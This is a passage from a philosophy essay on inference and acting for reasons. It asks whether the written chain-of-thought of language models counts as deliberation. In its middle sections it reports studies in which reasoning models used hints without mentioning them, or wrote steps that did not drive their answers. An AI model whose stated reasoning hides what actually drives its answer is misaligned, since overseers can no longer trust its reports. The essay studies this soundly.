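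For Ruth to reason from the price to a conclusion about the sale, one thought must do more than cause the other. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, imagines a habitually depressed man who always follows the thought that he is having fun with the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, without any accident like the waiter's shaking hands, but the man doesn't infer the second from the first.

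Boghossian thinks the missing element is a "taking". According to his taking condition, a thinker who infers something must take his premises to support his conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. This would explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Even if the theorem follows from them, an ordinary person can't see this without a very long proof. Boghossian's paper deals only with reasoning about what to believe, but the idea extends easily to choice. Ruth would have to take the higher price to count in favour of selling to the developer.

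The condition may demand too much, as Boghossian himself recognises. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so his friend must be behind the hedge. The boy seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise, or of one belief supporting another.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, add that the condition may lead to a regress. Suppose the taking is a belief that the bicycle's position supports the conclusion about the hedge. If the boy has to reason from this belief too, he needs a further belief that all his premises, including this one, support the conclusion, and so on without end. They find it more plausible that a reasoner only *treats* the premises as supporting the conclusion. Similarly, someone who walks across a plank treats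 it as strong enough to hold her, though she may not have thought about its strength.

Defenders of the condition point out that it would be very odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that the horoscope is no evidence that you will. McHugh and Way reply that this shows at most that a reasoner can't think her premises *fail* to support her conclusion. The boy doesn't think this about his premises, so he can still be reasoning.

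Boghossian answers in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) that the taking can be tacit and can guide reasoning without a further inference. He compares the taking to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls each stroke, although the player makes no inference about the particular ball.

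Boghossian excludes computers from inference because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, and at most blame the people who design, build or use them. But this exclusion comes more from his choice of subject, inference for which the thinker is responsible, than from how computers work. He allows that a less demanding notion of inference may fit what machines and animals do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) offer such a notion in *Inferential Transitions*. In their view, a transition between language-like thoughts can involve an implicit taking if a rule built into the system guides it. Millière and Buckner describe a network that may come close. It learned to follow chains of assignments in short programs. For example, given a = 5, b = a and c = b, it could work out c. It used the same procedure whatever the letters and numbers were, whereas the depressed man's habit works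 only for thoughts about fun. It is unclear whether the network's states are language-like in the right way. In models trained on ordinary text, general knowledge can also override such a procedure, so that the model, like people, sometimes rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is hard to believe.

### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Many intentional acts involve little or no deliberation. In another of Boghossian's examples, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. He does this for a reason, though he hardly has to think about it. A driver who swerves to avoid a child has even less time to think. The tennis player's stroke may be as fast as a blink, but it depends on what he is trying to do. If he had decided to let his niece win, he would have hit the same ball into the net.

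Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, looks for a middle way between views that require deliberation and views that require only a desire and a belief. He thinks acting for a reason involves taking something as a reason. The driver could presumably take the child's presence as a reason to swerve without deliberating.

In 2012, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that people must be able to act for reasons without deliberating, because deliberating is itself something people do.

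1. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. Ruth thinks about the offers because a lot of money is at stake.
2. Suppose that people could do something for a reason only if they had deliberated about it first.
3. Then Ruth must have deliberated about whether to think about the offers.
4. She did that for a reason too, so she must have deliberated about it as well, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, so nobody could ever act for a reason.

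People do act for reasons, so the supposition must be false. One could reply that deliberation may accompany an act instead of preceding it, or that the person only needs to have been able to deliberate. Arpaly and Schroeder think these versions lead to regresses or similar problems. For example, if Ruth had to deliberate about each deliberation during it, she would need to carry out infinitely many deliberations at once.

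A better reply is that the series could end with some deliberation that Ruth does for no reason, just as people drum on the table for no reason. This is consistent, but it implies that whatever she does for a reason ultimately depends on deliberation she did for no reason. It also doesn't help with the driver, who doesn't seem to deliberate at all. Arpaly and Schroeder repeat the argument in their book *In Praise of Desire*, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the argument "somewhat inconclusive" because their opponents have several defences.

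A similar problem arises for Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises something as a reason and this recognition motivates her. According to a University of Pennsylvania talk abstract, this requirement seems to generate a vicious regress, and Korsgaard's later work is partly a response to it. If recognising a reason were itself an act done for a reason, it would require a further act of recognition, and so on. Korsgaard could avoid the regress if people can recognise reasons without doing so for a reason, much as they can see a chair without deciding to.

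Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. Deliberation depends on these processes and is useful in difficult cases. If they are right, a trained system's selection could be intentional even if the system didn't deliberate. But a thermostat doesn't deliberate either, so we still need evidence of intention, such as a change in the system's behaviour when an outcome loses its value. A network that picks a move in a fraction of a second could in principle provide that evidence.

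### Reasoning in writing

Since 2024, developers have trained some language models to write out reasoning before they answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training usually rewards only a correct final answer. It doesn't directly reward the reasoning for being valid or for describing how the model reached its answer.

The written text does let the model compute more, because the model can write down a partial result, read it back and continue from there, as people do when they multiply large numbers on paper. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems that require many sequential steps, including some the network couldn't solve in a single pass.

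The text often looks like deliberation too. It may compare several options, give reasons for each, and correct a mistake partway through. But the answer might not depend on what the text states. Even if it does, it might also depend on something the text leaves out.

To test for omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes use hints they don't mention, and warned against relying on the reasoning as a record of what drives the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Feng and colleagues found that three reasoning models were substantially more likely to mention the hints they used than similar models not trained to reason, but the study tested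 only hints that might lead a model to agree with an answer to please the user.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose a student overhears that the answer is C, looks for a proof of C and finds one. She may now believe C because of the proof. If she doesn't mention what she overheard, her explanation is incomplete, but the proof still supports her answer.

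Someone can also deliberate about a choice and leave an influence out of their explanation. The employer who favoured his old college still considered the candidate's experience. The hint tests are therefore better evidence about whether a model can report all its reasons than about whether it weighs any.

### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes how Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model adds up a column of numbers in writing and still gives the right total after someone changes an intermediate sum, it probably didn't use that sum. Paraphrasing is a control, because an answer that depends on the meaning of the reasoning should stay the same when only the wording changes.

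A 2025 study of openly available reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their steps had little effect on their answers to maths questions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that removing half of the steps barely affected the models' performance. The removed steps may still have been part of the reasoning. If someone checks a sum twice, either check could be left out without changing the total. Ruth might likewise consider renting out the house, reject the idea, and make the same decision she would have made if it had never occurred to her.

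The text can also help when it has no meaning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked as well as readable reasoning. The dots gave the network more steps to compute in, but they contained no reasons.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether reasoning has to be valid to be useful. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The examples included a record of how a standard search program, called A*, had found each path. At every stage, A* examines the square with the lowest value of

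steps taken so far + remaining distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

For example, a square five steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, has a value of 5 + (3 + 2) = 10. A square six steps from the start, and one column and one row from the goal, has a value of 6 + (1 + 1) = 8, so the program examines it first. Because the rule is exact, the researchers could automatically check whether each line of a model's reasoning was valid, which is rarely possible with reasoning in English.

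Models trained on correct records of reasoning often found a correct path even when the reasoning they wrote was invalid. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that the reasoning had nothing to do with the maze it was paired with. These models did about as well overall, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further training by reward produced more correct paths without making the reasoning more valid. The length of the reasoning also had little to do with how much computation a maze required.

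This is strong evidence that written reasoning can improve a model's answers without working as reasoning. But training on irrelevant records rewards a model for ignoring their content, so this result doesn't show that other models ignore theirs. The finding that models produced correct paths after invalid reasoning is more relevant to that question. Even so, these models were small and trained only on mazes, whereas a large language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people give reasons and act on them.

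### The dispute in 2026

Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling a model's intermediate tokens "thoughts" is dangerous. Kambhampati hypothesizes, according to Quanta Magazine, that this text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. In his view, it makes the model more likely to retrieve a useful pattern from its training, and the words themselves hardly matter.

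Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's model reasons as a human would. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a well-known open problem in mathematics. This shows that the model can reach difficult results, but it doesn't show whether the model's written steps led to them. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep raw reasoning private, so outsiders can't easily run these tests on the most capable models. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that results from smaller models may not apply to the most capable ones.

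In the results so far, written reasoning is faithful in some cases and not in others. According to *Lie to Me*, this depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A model may need its written steps for a long calculation, but when it could answer a question immediately, the steps it writes may have no effect on the answer.

### What would count as deliberation

Suppose a language agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, has to book one of two flights. One is cheap but leaves 30 minutes to change planes, and the other is direct but expensive. The agent writes that 30 minutes is too short and books the direct flight. If it deliberated, the short connection should have counted against the cheap flight and affected what it booked.

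To test this, we could change the connection to three hours, both in the timetable and in the agent's written reasoning, then let the agent write its own conclusion. It should be more willing to book the cheap flight. As a control, we could change the colour of the plane, which shouldn't matter. If we changed only the written reasoning, the agent might notice the conflict with the timetable and check it. That would be a sign of reconsideration, even if its final choice stayed the same.

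The agent should also be able to delay its choice when it needs more information. It might ask the traveller how much a missed connection would matter, or wait for a price. Once it has chosen a flight, it should book it and stop comparing the others unless something relevant changes. An agent that passed these tests in varied situations would have the main features of deliberation, at least as functionalists understand it.

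The deliberation wouldn't have to be in the text. If an agent ignored changes to its written reasoning but internally represented both flights and weighed price against risk, it could be deliberating while writing something irrelevant. People can also think one thing through while talking about another.

Some philosophers set stricter conditions. Boghossian requires the agent to be responsible for its reasoning, and Dung requires it to reflect on its own reasons. The agent might meet Dung's condition if it could recognise that it had been giving too much weight to price and correct this in later bookings.

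### Seven cases compared

In the table, "settling" means adopting a course and keeping to it without starting over at every step. "Weighing" means comparing considerations as reasons, not just adding up numbers. "Disputed" marks cells where philosophers disagree or the evidence is still inconclusive.

| Case | Represented outcome | Settling on one course | Access to its own reasons | Weighing of reasons |
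|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed: its setting may represent a temperature, or only do so for its users | No | No | No |
| Gradient step | No: it uses only the effect of small changes on the error | No | No | No: it adds up effects on the error |
| Rat's habit | No: the situation triggers the response | No | No | No |
| Trained policy without look-ahead | Disputed: it may estimate future reward without representing what will bring it | No: it selects again at each step | No | No: it compares actions by learned scores |
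| Planning network | Yes, in the best-studied cases | Disputed: nobody has tested whether it resists slightly better alternatives | No | Disputed: it seems to compare routes, but perhaps not as reasons |
| Reasoning language agent | Disputed: there is some evidence in simple tasks | Disputed: a written plan may work only as an instruction | Disputed: its reports are sometimes accurate but leave things out | Disputed: its written reasons may not drive its choice |
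| Deliberating person | Yes | Yes, once she has decided | Yes, though she can be wrong about them | Yes |
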